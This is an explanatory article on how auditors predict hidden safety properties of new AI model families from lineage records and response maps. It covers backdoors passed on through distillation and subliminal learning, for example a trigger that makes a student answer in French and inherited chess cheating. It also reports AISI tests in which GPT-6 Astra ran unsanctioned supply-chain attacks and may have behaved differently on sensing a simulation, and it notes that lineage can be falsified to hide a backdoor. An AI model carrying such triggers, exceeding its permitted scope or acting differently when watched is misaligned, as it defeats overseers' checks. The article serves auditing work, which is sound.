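# Reliability of proxy classifiers for hidden safety properties in new AI model families

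## What a proxy classifier infers about a model, and what makes a family new

A hidden property is a trait of an AI model that matters for safety but does not show in ordinary use. For example, someone may have planted a backdoor in the model (behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present), its training data may include restricted material, or a determined user may easily get past its safeguards. A proxy classifier is a rule that predicts a model's hidden property from features that went with that property in other, already examined models. Auditors would like to use such classifiers on newly released models, which often come from families with no examined members.

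An auditor might have 80 language models and know, for each, whether its developer fine-tuned it on restricted data. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen body of text.) The auditor then receives another model without that record, and can question it but cannot see its training data. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, set up almost exactly this case, along with two other audits of system prompts and document access. They made 100 variants of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by training LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model without changing its original ones. They trained fifty adapters on harmless topics from the Yahoo Answers site and the other fifty on mixtures that included "Politics & Government", which stood in for the sensitive material. They then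 trained a classifier on 80 randomly chosen variants and used it to classify the remaining 20.

The label is the recorded value of the hidden property for an examined model. Here it is 1 if the variant was exposed to political material and 0 if it was not. The features are whatever the auditor can observe for both examined and unexamined models. In the notation of Helm, Ohata and Priebe, the examined models and their labels are pairs $(f_1,y_1),\dots,(f_n,y_n)$, the new model is $f_{n+1}$, and a classifier $h$ assigns a label to a model. Its risk is the probability of a wrong label, $P[h(f_{n+1}) \neq y_{n+1}]$. In practice, $h$ takes as input a short vector of features that the auditor computes for each model.

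A proxy classifier labels whole models, whereas most classifiers in AI safety, such as content filters, label prompts or answers. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, put 100 questions to each of 550 variants of a model and plotted the result as 550 points, one per variant. Asking more questions makes each point more exact but doesn't add points, so an auditor who has examined 80 models has 80 training examples, however long the questionnaire is.

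A direct test measures the property on the new model itself. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues give two reasons why an auditor may have to do without one. The information may be unavailable, as when a company does not disclose whether it trained on copyrighted text, or the measurement may take too many resources to repeat for every model. Auditors also have many models to cover. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), found that much of their use in the American economy is hard to track and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

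### Where the features come from

A model's lineage is the record of which models it was fine-tuned, merged or distilled from. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, and distillation trains a model on the outputs of another. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano et al., 2025) treats fine-tuning and merging as a graph, with a link between each parent and child. A child starts from its parent's weights, so it probably keeps much of the parent's behaviour, and two children of one parent often behave alike. An auditor who relies on lineage can infer a new model's label from its relatives' labels without running the model, but needs an accurate record of its ancestry.

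An auditor can collect a model's answers even when the developer offers only a paid interface. The auditor sends the same questions to every model and converts each answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model, a network that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The auditor then uses the distances between the models' answers to build a response map, which shows each model as a point in a low-dimensional space. The main method for doing this is the Data Kernel Perspective Space (DKPS). Models that lie close together on the map form a cluster. A cluster may coincide with a line of descent but need not, since unrelated models can give similar answers.

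A model's internals are its weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a text. An auditor needs the model's files to access either. The auditor can compare weights number by number only between models of the same architecture, and has to summarise them first to compare across architectures. An activation probe is a small classifier applied to activations. It usually classifies one text at a time, so classifying the whole model requires pooling the results from many texts.

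### Two senses of "family"

Researchers use "model family" in two senses. It can mean all the models descended from the same pretrained base, which is the set of weights produced by the first and largest stage of training. It can also mean the models produced by one developer's common training process, even if the developer pretrained each generation from scratch. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) use the second sense in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit of 21 open-weight models, when they treat successive generations of Meta's Llama as one family. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) also uses the second sense, for a "DeepSeek-R1 family" whose smaller members are built on Llama and Qwen bases.

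Those smaller members show how the two senses come apart. DeepSeek made them by distilling its R1 reasoning model into other companies' models, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) lists Qwen2.5 32B as the base of the 32-billion-parameter version. By base, then, this model belongs with Alibaba's Qwen; by developer, it belongs with DeepSeek. Al Hasan and Biswas tested it beside Alibaba's own instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B. On the toxic prompts of OR-Bench, a public test set, the DeepSeek version gave a harmful answer 15.69% of the time and the Alibaba version 0.00%. An auditor who copied the label across from the shared base would have got this one badly wrong. (The 7-billion pair in the same audit looks even more dramatic, 29.71% against 0.16%, but there DeepSeek started from Qwen's mathematics model, so the bases differ as well.)

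Grouping models by developer isn't reliable either. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested two models that DeepSeek had distilled from the same teacher. The distilled version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 81.88% for safety, below the 91.64% of Alibaba's instruction-tuned model, while the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.45%, above the 69.18% of Meta's. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) lists family, architecture, post-training and distillation as separate factors in a model's safety. It seems right to likewise record a model's base and developer separately instead of using one label for both.

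The record of a model's ancestry is sometimes missing. In March 2026 the software company Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as an extension of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but Cursor's launch post left that out. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the ancestry came out only after Kimi employees looked into the model. It is still unclear how much Composer 2 resembles Kimi K2.5. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that a Cursor vice president put the base's share of the total computation at about a quarter. Composer 2.5 kept the Kimi base, but Cursor said in May that it was training a much larger model from scratch, which will have the same developer as Composer 2 but not the same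 base.

### Three kinds of new model

The easiest new model for a proxy classifier is a fine-tune of a known base, such as another Qwen variant in the adapter experiment. A successor from a known developer is harder. Its base is newly pretrained, but the auditor has labelled the developer's earlier models. A model with no known relative is hardest, either because a new developer built it from scratch or because nobody disclosed what it descends from. Which category a model is put in depends on what the auditor knows. Before the disclosure that Composer 2 was a heavily retrained Kimi, an auditor would have taken it for a successor to Cursor's Composer 1.5.

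There is some reason for optimism about successor models, because Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal and harmful compliance vary less within a developer's line than across lines. But the evidence is thin. Their variance tests on the Llama and Qwen generations fall short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07 for refusals, 0.14 for harmful compliance), and the claim rests on one benchmark, ToxiGen. Even on ToxiGen, Llama's refusal rate on harmless prompts went from 6.62% to 17.08% and back to 8.61% over three generations. On OR-Bench, harmful compliance fell from 4.30% in Qwen-1.5-7B to 0.16% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Al Hasan and Biswas add that they cannot tell from their data whether the pattern will hold for future generations, since a developer may change its post-training objectives.

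Success on fine-tunes of a known base is weak evidence that a classifier will work on models with no known relative. In the adapter experiment, all 100 variants share a base, a fine-tuning method and a source of text. Only the mixture of topics differs systematically between the two classes, so almost any consistent difference in their answers is a clue to the label. Answers from an unrelated developer's model will differ from those of all 100 variants in length, tone and knowledge, for reasons that have nothing to do with political training data. The classifier must still return a 0 or a 1, and which one it returns depends on where those irrelevant differences fall relative to a boundary it learned among Qwen variants.

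The theory has the same gap, because Helm, Ohata and Priebe assume that the examined models are independent draws from a single population, and their guarantees cover only new models from that population. A model from a new family generally breaks this assumption, a problem known as distribution shift, and the guarantees then do not apply. A large sample can also mislead, since 80 fine-tuned variants of one base model show how fine-tuning data affects that base but count as only one observation of a base model. In the related field of performance prediction, Tamura and colleagues cite earlier work that found large errors when researchers applied scaling trends from one family to a structurally different one.

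A held-out-family test addresses the question directly by keeping every model of a family out of training and using that family only for evaluation. A random split, like the one in the adapter experiment, puts close relatives in both the training and evaluation sets. The definition of "family" matters here again. If a tester holds out everything from DeepSeek but trains on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the training set still contains close relatives of the DeepSeek distillations.

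### Counting the errors

Suppose an auditor runs a proxy classifier on 200 models and later learns the truth about all of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Has the property | Lacks the property | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the model | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Classifier clears the model | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The classifier missed four of the 20 models that have the property, a false negative rate of 20%. It also flagged 18 of the 180 harmless models, a false positive rate of 10%. If the property is a backdoor, a false negative may put a compromised model into service, while a false positive leads to an unnecessary inspection. An auditor therefore most wants to know the false negative rate, which a single combined error figure doesn't show.

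The base rate is the share of models in the population that have the property, here 20 in 200, or 10%. A classifier's results are hard to interpret without it. The classifier in the table labels 178 models correctly, or 89%, but a rule that cleared every model would label 90% correctly. Only 16 of the classifier's 34 flags are correct. Helm, Ohata and Priebe gave half of their Qwen variants the property, so guessing would score 50% and accuracy is easy to interpret. Outside such experiments, the base rate is usually unknown, and a flag is less likely to be correct where the property is rarer.

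Many classifiers also output a probability. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often models actually have the property, so about 30% of the models it gives a 30% chance should have it. If the classifier in the table had given each of the 34 models it flagged a 90% probability, it would have been badly overconfident, since only 47% of those flags were right. A classifier can be well calibrated on the families it learned from but poorly calibrated on a new one, where its probabilities may look just as certain.

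### What a few queries can measure

A proxy is worth having only if the direct test is expensive or impossible, which varies greatly between properties. Refusal rates are easy to measure directly, so there is no need to infer them from related models. If a model refuses about 10% of harmless prompts, a random sample of 400 gives the rate with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/400}$, or 1.5 percentage points. Scoring is not much of an obstacle either. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the same answers, the two sets of refusal rates correlated at 0.990.

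Resistance to misuse is harder to establish. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that obtain a harmful answer. A tester can measure it directly, but the result holds only for the attacks tried, and someone has to decide which answers count as harmful. On harmful compliance, a related measure that uses toxic prompts, the correlation between the same two judges fell to 0.356, and their figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 0.11% and 1.12%. This disagreement matters for proxy classifiers because a classifier trained on one judge's labels learns to predict that judge's decisions.

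In this audit, a model's refusal rate on harmless prompts, which is easier to measure, could not stand in for its rate of complying with harmful ones. The correlation between the two across the 21 models was −0.032. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, refused 40.70% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but still gave harmful answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones.

Prompting a model can easily miss a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. If a share $p$ of the tester's prompts would set it off, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. For a fault that shows in one prompt in a hundred, 400 prompts will miss it less than 2% of the time. But if the trigger is one exact sequence of three tokens (the word fragments a model reads) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{15}$ possible sequences. A tester who knows nothing about the trigger and tries ten million of them has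 covered only one in a hundred million, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

An auditor who doubts a proxy for refusal rates or toxicity can pay for the direct test. A backdoor may have no such test, so the proxy is most useful where its mistakes are hardest to catch. The labels for backdoors also have to come largely from models that researchers poisoned themselves, and the auditor has to assume that a real attacker's model would resemble those. Restricted training data lies somewhere between these cases. No single answer need reveal it, but it may shift many answers slightly, and the auditor can compare those shifts with a set of labelled models.

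## Predicting a trait from a model's lineage

A model's ancestry is the easiest evidence for an auditor to get, and the simplest way to use it is to copy the parent model's label to the child. Tamura and colleagues developed two more careful versions of this idea and tested them on thousands of public models. They predicted benchmark scores rather than safety, but an auditor could apply the same arithmetic to any label.

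### Averaging over relatives

Both methods start from the lineage graph, which links a fine-tuned model to its parent and a merged model to each of its parents. The links are undirected and equally weighted.

Let $z_{u,i}$ be 1 if model $u$ solves problem $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Lineage averaging predicts a new model's result on a problem from the results of its neighbours $N(u)$, the models a short path away in the graph:

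$$\hat{z}_{u,i} = \frac{1}{|N(u)|}\sum_{u' \in N(u)} z_{u',i}$$

Suppose the new model is a merge of three parents, two of which solve a certain problem. The estimate for the merged model is 2/3. If the label were "contains a backdoor" and one parent had one, the estimate would be 1/3. But a merge may keep a parent's backdoor or destroy it, and the formula doesn't account for how often each happens, so 1/3 is not yet a useful probability. An auditor would have to check the estimates against merges that someone had examined directly.

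### Adding a lineage penalty to matrix factorization

Averaging ignores everything except the relatives. Tamura and colleagues' second method, lineage-regularized matrix factorization, also learns from patterns in which models solve which problems. It gives each model a short vector $m_u$ and each problem a vector $x_i$, and predicts the chance of a correct answer as $\hat{z}_{u,i} = \sigma(m_u x_i^\top)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses the vectors that minimise this objective:

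$$\mathcal{O} = -\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(u,i)\in\Omega}\log p_{u,i} + \lambda_{L2}\big(\|M\|_F^2+\|X\|_F^2\big) + \lambda_{\mathcal{X}}\,\mathcal{O}^{(\mathcal{X})} + \lambda_{\mathcal{M}}\,\mathcal{O}^{(\mathcal{M})}$$

The first term measures how badly the predictions fit the recorded results $\Omega$. In it, $p_{u,i}$ is the probability that the method gave to the actual result, which is $\hat{z}_{u,i}$ if the model solved the problem and $1-\hat{z}_{u,i}$ if it failed. The second keeps all the vectors small ($M$ and $X$ are the tables of model and problem vectors). The third pulls together the vectors of problems with similar wording. The last is the lineage penalty:

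$$\mathcal{O}^{(\mathcal{M})} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{u,v} A_{u,v}\,\|m_u - m_v\|^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(M^\top L M)$$

Here $A_{u,v}$ is 1 if models $u$ and $v$ are linked and 0 otherwise. The sum includes every linked pair twice, so the factor of one half makes each link count once. The form on the right uses the graph Laplacian $L = D - A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each model's number of links. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term matters.

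To continue the example, suppose each vector is a single number and training has placed the three parents at 2.0, 1.4 and −0.4. The merged model has no recorded answers, so the first term doesn't involve it. If the parents stay where they are, its position $m$ depends almost entirely on the lineage penalty, $(m-2.0)^2 + (m-1.4)^2 + (m+0.4)^2$. The penalty is smallest at the parents' mean, $m = 1.0$, where it equals 3.12, compared with 6.12 at $m = 2.0$. For a problem with $x = 1$, the predicted chance of success is $\sigma(1.0)$, or about 0.73. Once the merged model has answered some problems, the first term can move it away from the mean.

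By the same arithmetic, a model with no known relatives and no recorded answers gets a prediction of $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ for every problem, because the lineage penalty vanishes and the second term shrinks the model's vector to zero. Lineage averaging doesn't help either, because the model has no relatives to average over. Tamura and colleagues concede that their approach is less effective for new architectures without clear lineage, which is the case that matters most for a new model family.

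### How well lineage predicts capability

Tamura and colleagues took their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results on six benchmarks with about 21,000 problems. Their first experiment used 143 descendants of Qwen2.5-7B, with 105 for training, 20 for tuning and 18 for testing. The second used 2,934 models of many architectures, with 2,534 for training and 200 each for tuning and testing. They compared their methods with a neural network that received each model's architecture, size and type (fine-tuned, merged or other). The figures are correlations between predicted and actual scores.

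| Method | Qwen2.5-7B descendants | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage-regularized factorization | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Lineage averaging | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Neural network with model attributes | 0.460 | 0.256 |

Factorization performed best in both experiments, but it's hard to tell how much of its success is due to lineage. None of the three methods is the same factorization without the lineage penalty, which would be the natural comparison. The accuracy of factorization's individual predictions also barely changed as Tamura and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-3}$. They interpret this as robustness, but it would also be expected if the penalty had little effect. Averaging tests lineage more directly, and among the Qwen models it did worse than a network whose only useful attribute was the model's type, since those models all had the same architecture and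 size.

The Qwen test set is also small, at 18 models. A rough 95% interval around the correlation of 0.719 runs from 0.38 to 0.89, and the interval around 0.367 includes zero.

Averaging did much worse on some abilities than on others. Within the Qwen set, its correlation was 0.612 on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and only 0.175 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Tamura and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following much more than difficult reasoning. That is plausible, but the contrast disappeared in the mixed set, where the correlations were 0.379 on MuSR and 0.373 on IFEval.

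If their explanation is right, auditors probably can't use a parent model's record to predict refusal well, because developers mostly teach a model to refuse harmful requests in the same late stages of training that teach it to follow instructions.

These are all capability scores, and neither experiment held out a whole family. Every model in the first experiment descends from one base model, and the second put related models in both the training and test sets, which the methods need to work. A high correlation also only means that the predictions rise and fall with the true values. Predictions of exactly half each model's true attack success rate would correlate perfectly.

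### What fine-tuning changes

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a fine-tuned model's safety moves from its parent's. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on four datasets without openly harmful requests, then attacked each version with the same kind of prompts. The original model gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time. The rate rose to 41.85% after training on ordinary instructions that included safety topics and to 44.85% after training on ordinary instructions without them. Training on computer code raised it to 45.40% when the code had security flaws and, oddly, to 47.85% when it didn't.

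An auditor who copied the parent's rate to these four children would have been wrong by 1.1 to 7.1 percentage points, with an average error of 4.2. Wang and colleagues used a more elaborate method. They averaged the base model's internal activations over the training data, added that average to its activations while it answered test questions, and measured how its behaviour changed. This method's predictions for the same four models were off by 4.0 points on average, so copying the parent was about as good here, even though Wang and colleagues chose their method's best result from a range of settings.

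The parent model's label did not predict some other traits. The same researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 8,747 examples built to favour Ronald Reagan covertly. Human annotators and language models had screened the examples for any visible connection to him. The share of answers naming Reagan as a favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%, while the activation method predicted only 22%. Even fine-tuning on a neutral dataset cut the share naming New York as a favourite place from 75.8% to 0.8%.

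These results concern a favourite city rather than a safety property, but they suggest that an auditor needs to know what data a developer trained a model on, as well as which model the developer started from. A model can inherit its base model's traits closely after a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning. But DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B gave harmful answers far more often than Alibaba's model from the same base.

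### What distillation passes on

Distillation adds a second kind of ancestor, because a student model learns from a teacher's outputs whatever base model it started from. The student can also inherit traits that those outputs do not show, which Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning. In experiments reported in 2025 and later published in *Nature*, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a student on them, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more often, although its training data contained nothing about owls.

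In these experiments, the preference passed between models with the same base but not between models with different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model, as summarised in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026). Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the loss the teacher was trained on. Roughly, learning to reproduce the teacher's numbers pushes the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's training did. Imitation need not have this effect if the two models start from different weights.

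Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base helps a student pick up its teacher's trait but isn't necessary. Auditors therefore can't ignore a teacher with a different base. The researchers tested preferences for animals in small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, for which they could vary the initial weights, the order of the training data and the architecture separately. Control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students.

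| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Blank and colleagues concluded that no transfer occurred between two larger models, Qwen and OLMo. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), they trained each model on numbers generated by the other, using teachers that preferred one of three animals. For example, OLMo's rate of naming the tiger fell from 11.3% to 6.2% after it learned from a Qwen teacher that preferred tigers. This finding may be compatible with that of Tang and colleagues, who searched many training settings for any sign of transfer.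 Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. Ordinary distillation through numbers may well transfer nothing measurable between unrelated models.

Numbers are unusual training data, though. Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs that Tang and colleagues tested. In 13 pairs, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

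Tamura and colleagues' graph has no links for distillation, so it can't represent this route. Its links are also equal and undirected, which is a poor description of how traits move. The bear preference transferred from the smallest Pythia model to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but little transferred back from any of them. A lineage record used for safety should probably list the teacher model as well as the base model, with the direction and method of each step.

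Dubiński and colleagues showed that traits more worrying than animal preferences can pass in the same way between models with a shared base. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, which works like a backdoor. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of those with men's names. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat in every game against a chess program. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

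The French backdoor is a problem for any classifier that uses yes-or-no labels. The teacher clearly has the backdoor, but a student that shows it a quarter of the time could be labeled either way, depending on the auditor's threshold. Dubiński and colleagues also found that the amount of transfer was sensitive to the training setup, so an auditor can't assume that every student of this teacher would show the backdoor at the same rate.

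#### Inheritance over ten generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a trait through a longer lineage of models. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour owls, collected number sequences from it and kept only those without words. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these sequences, collected numbers from that copy, and repeated the process until they had ten generations. They ran the whole experiment three times.

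They measured the trait in two ways. The first was to ask each model 20 questions about choosing an animal and count the answers that mentioned an owl. The second was an activation probe. For each question $q$, they computed

$$\pi(M,q) = \hat{v}^\top\big[h(M,q) - h(\text{Base},q)\big]$$

where $h$ is a model's internal state after reading the question and $\hat{v}$ is the direction in which training on owls had moved the teachers. The probe therefore measures how far a student has moved from the original model along the teachers' path. To avoid circularity, Vo and colleagues scored each line of descent with a direction taken only from the other two teachers.

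The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their immediate students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 tries. The probe reading fell more slowly. In the layer the researchers mainly used, the tenth generation's reading was still 57.5% of the teachers'.

When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the standing instruction present throughout training, the tenth-generation models gave no owl answers, but the probe stayed positive on every question. To check that the trait was still there, the researchers subtracted the original model's activations from each tenth-generation model's and added the difference to the original model's activations as it answered. At the strongest setting, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the system prompt.

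A behavioural test without the system prompt would have given these models a label of 0, and a classifier trained on such labels would have learned that the trait disappears. An auditor couldn't easily use the probe instead, because building it requires access to the teachers and knowledge of the trait. A positive reading also isn't specific to the trait, since a decoy direction with no owl content produced one too. Vo and colleagues picked two of the three teachers because a high share of their output passed the filter, so the decay rates describe these three lines and not distillation in general.

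Their other teachers show why that choice matters. Eight teachers, trained identically apart from the random seed, all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their output that consisted only of numbers ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers started only one line from a teacher with little usable output, and that teacher did not pass on the trait. An auditor who tested the teachers' behaviour would have given all eight the same label, which would have been a poor predictor of whether their students had the trait.

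A student may also pick up a trait that differs from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a matrix of transfer from each teacher trait to each possible student trait, in which off-diagonal entries can be larger than diagonal ones. For example, a teacher that favours emerald might raise a student's preference for another colour more than its preference for emerald. An auditor who checks the students only for the teacher's known fault could miss a related one.

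### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

An auditor often knows only that a successor model comes from the same company as its predecessor. The obvious guess is that the predecessor's label still applies, and researchers who predict jailbreak success use a similar same-provider rule as a baseline. This guess can be very wrong, as with two OpenAI models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and compared it with two earlier OpenAI models on a security task in a simulation, looking for attacks on software outside the permitted scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Using Sol's rate to predict Astra's would have given less than a quarter of the actual rate, and averaging the two earlier models'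 rates would have given only about 3%.

AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity, and it warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Still, AISI's own summary of 28 September 2026 gives the same ordering, saying that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models did.

OpenAI's tests suggest the opposite. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in browsing and office work. An auditor could therefore label Astra as either better or worse than its predecessor, depending on whose test they used.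 Both results could be right, since they concern different situations.

Part of the gap AISI found may also reflect skill. A model that can't finish an attack gets a low score whatever it tries to do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI test of breaking into a hardened simulated network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. If Sol sometimes attempted the out-of-scope attacks and failed, its 6.3% would understate how often it was disposed to make them. A label that mixes disposition with ability will tend to rise across generations as models become more capable, even if their disposition stays the same.

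AISI found information about earlier incidents valuable in assessing a model, but added that a full assessment also has to find failures that no previous model has shown. A model's lineage can't predict those failures, because none of its relatives has been labeled as having them.

### Recovering an undisclosed lineage

These predictions require the auditor to know the model's relatives. Tamura and colleagues built their graph from tags on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and from configuration files that some merged models include. This information comes from the people who upload the models, who often leave it out. Of the 200 models in the mixed test set, 80 were original base models or models with missing lineage data.

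Even careful records of a model's lineage can be wrong. The Pythia project released a set of models described as differing only in their initial weights. Tang and colleagues wanted to use such models, but found that these all had the same initial weights, and had to retrain two themselves.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an auditor can check its claimed parent by comparing the two models' weights. Light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the child's weights still resemble the parent's. Unrelated models with the same architecture start from different random numbers, so their weights don't resemble each other in this way. The comparison is harder after heavy retraining, as with Cursor's Composer 2.

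If the model is available only through a paid interface, the auditor has to work from its answers. The auditor can give the suspect model, a possible parent and several unrelated models the same thousand unfinished sentences, and count how often the suspect chooses the same next word as each of the others. The unrelated models are essential because any two good language models will often agree. Suppose the suspect matches the possible parent on 620 sentences and no unrelated model on more than 480. Each share has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 14 points is very unlikely to be chance. But the gap doesn't prove that one model is a fine-tune of the other, because a model distilled from the possible parent, or one that shares a parent with it, would also agree with it unusually often.

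A developer can make its models easier to trace by adding a watermark, a slight statistical bias in their choice of words. Vo and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a watermark carried over to a student model trained on the marked text. The trace was too weak for an ordinary detector, but a specially designed test could find it. This helps only if the teacher's developer added the watermark before the teacher generated the training text, and it identifies the student's teacher rather than its base model.

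Mistakes at this stage directly affect the prediction. In the earlier example, three parents at 2.0, 1.4 and −0.4 gave the merged model a 73% chance of solving the problem. If the auditor wrongly adds a fourth parent at −3.0, the mean falls to zero and the prediction to 50%. If the auditor instead misses the parent at −0.4, the mean rises to 1.7 and the prediction to 85%.

For a backdoor, the serious mistake is to assign a compromised model's child to a clean parent. Suppose a child has the backdoor exactly when its parent does. If the auditor traces one in five children of compromised models to clean models, the classifier will clear those children, and its false negative rate will be 20%.

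Recorded lineage may be least accurate for the models that an auditor most needs to catch, because someone who has planted a backdoor has a reason to name a false parent or to retrain the model until its resemblance to the real parent fades.

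## Predicting a trait from a model's answers

An auditor who doesn't know a model's ancestry can still question it and place it on a response map, usually with the Data Kernel Perspective Space (DKPS). An ordinary classifier then predicts the label from the model's position. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights or have to score its answers.

### Building the map

Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, set out the procedure as an algorithm. The auditor puts the same $m$ questions to all $n$ models, and repeats each question $k$ times if the answers vary from one attempt to the next. An embedding model turns every answer into a list of $p$ numbers, and the auditor averages the $k$ lists for each question. Model $i$ is now a table $\bar{X}_i$ with $m$ rows and $p$ columns. The distance between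 two models is

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,\|\bar{X}_i - \bar{X}_j\|_F$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $D_{ij}$ is therefore a typical gap between the two models' average answers to the same question. (Earlier papers divide by $m$ instead, which changes only the scale of the map when the questions are fixed.)

Multidimensional scaling turns these distances into coordinates. In its classical form, the auditor squares every distance and computes

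$$G = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,H D^{\circ 2} H, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $D^{\circ 2}$ is the table of squared distances and $H$ subtracts the row and column averages. Each of the $d$ largest eigenvalues of $G$ gives one axis of the map. A model's coordinate on that axis is its entry in the matching eigenvector, scaled to length 1, times the square root of the eigenvalue. The models differ most along the axes with the largest eigenvalues.

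Consider four models and four questions, with an embedding so crude that it turns each answer into a single number.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Model B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Model C | 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Model D | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Because there are four questions, the formula halves the ordinary distance between two rows. A and B are 1 apart, A and C are 3 apart, and A and D are $\sqrt{2^2+6^2}/2$, or 3.16, apart. The eigenvalues of $G$ are 9, 1, 0 and 0, so two axes reproduce all the distances. A lies at (−1.5, −0.5), B at (−1.5, 0.5), C at (1.5, −0.5) and D at (1.5, 0.5). The first, longer axis comes from question 2 and the second from question 1.

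Suppose the auditor has labels for A, B and C and wants one for D. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives D the same label as C, its nearest neighbour. This label is correct if the trait affects answers to question 2, but may be wrong if the trait affects answers to question 1, because D should then get B's label. Keeping only the long axis would make this worse, because C and D would then be at the same point. If the auditor had never asked question 2, D would have been at the same point as B.

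The auditor normally rebuilds the map with the new model included. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues mention techniques for adding a model to a finished map instead, which is slightly less accurate. Either way, any model that answers the questions gets a position on the map, even if it is very different from the others.

### How many answers the map needs

A map made from a few answers per question is an estimate of the map that unlimited answers would give. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) proves that the estimate approaches the true map, apart from shifts and rotations, as the number of answers per question, $k$, grows. The main condition is that the variance of a model's answers, averaged over the questions, grows more slowly than $k$. Under further assumptions, the result still holds when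 the auditor keeps adding questions and models.

Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues later bounded the error for a finite number of answers. With high probability,

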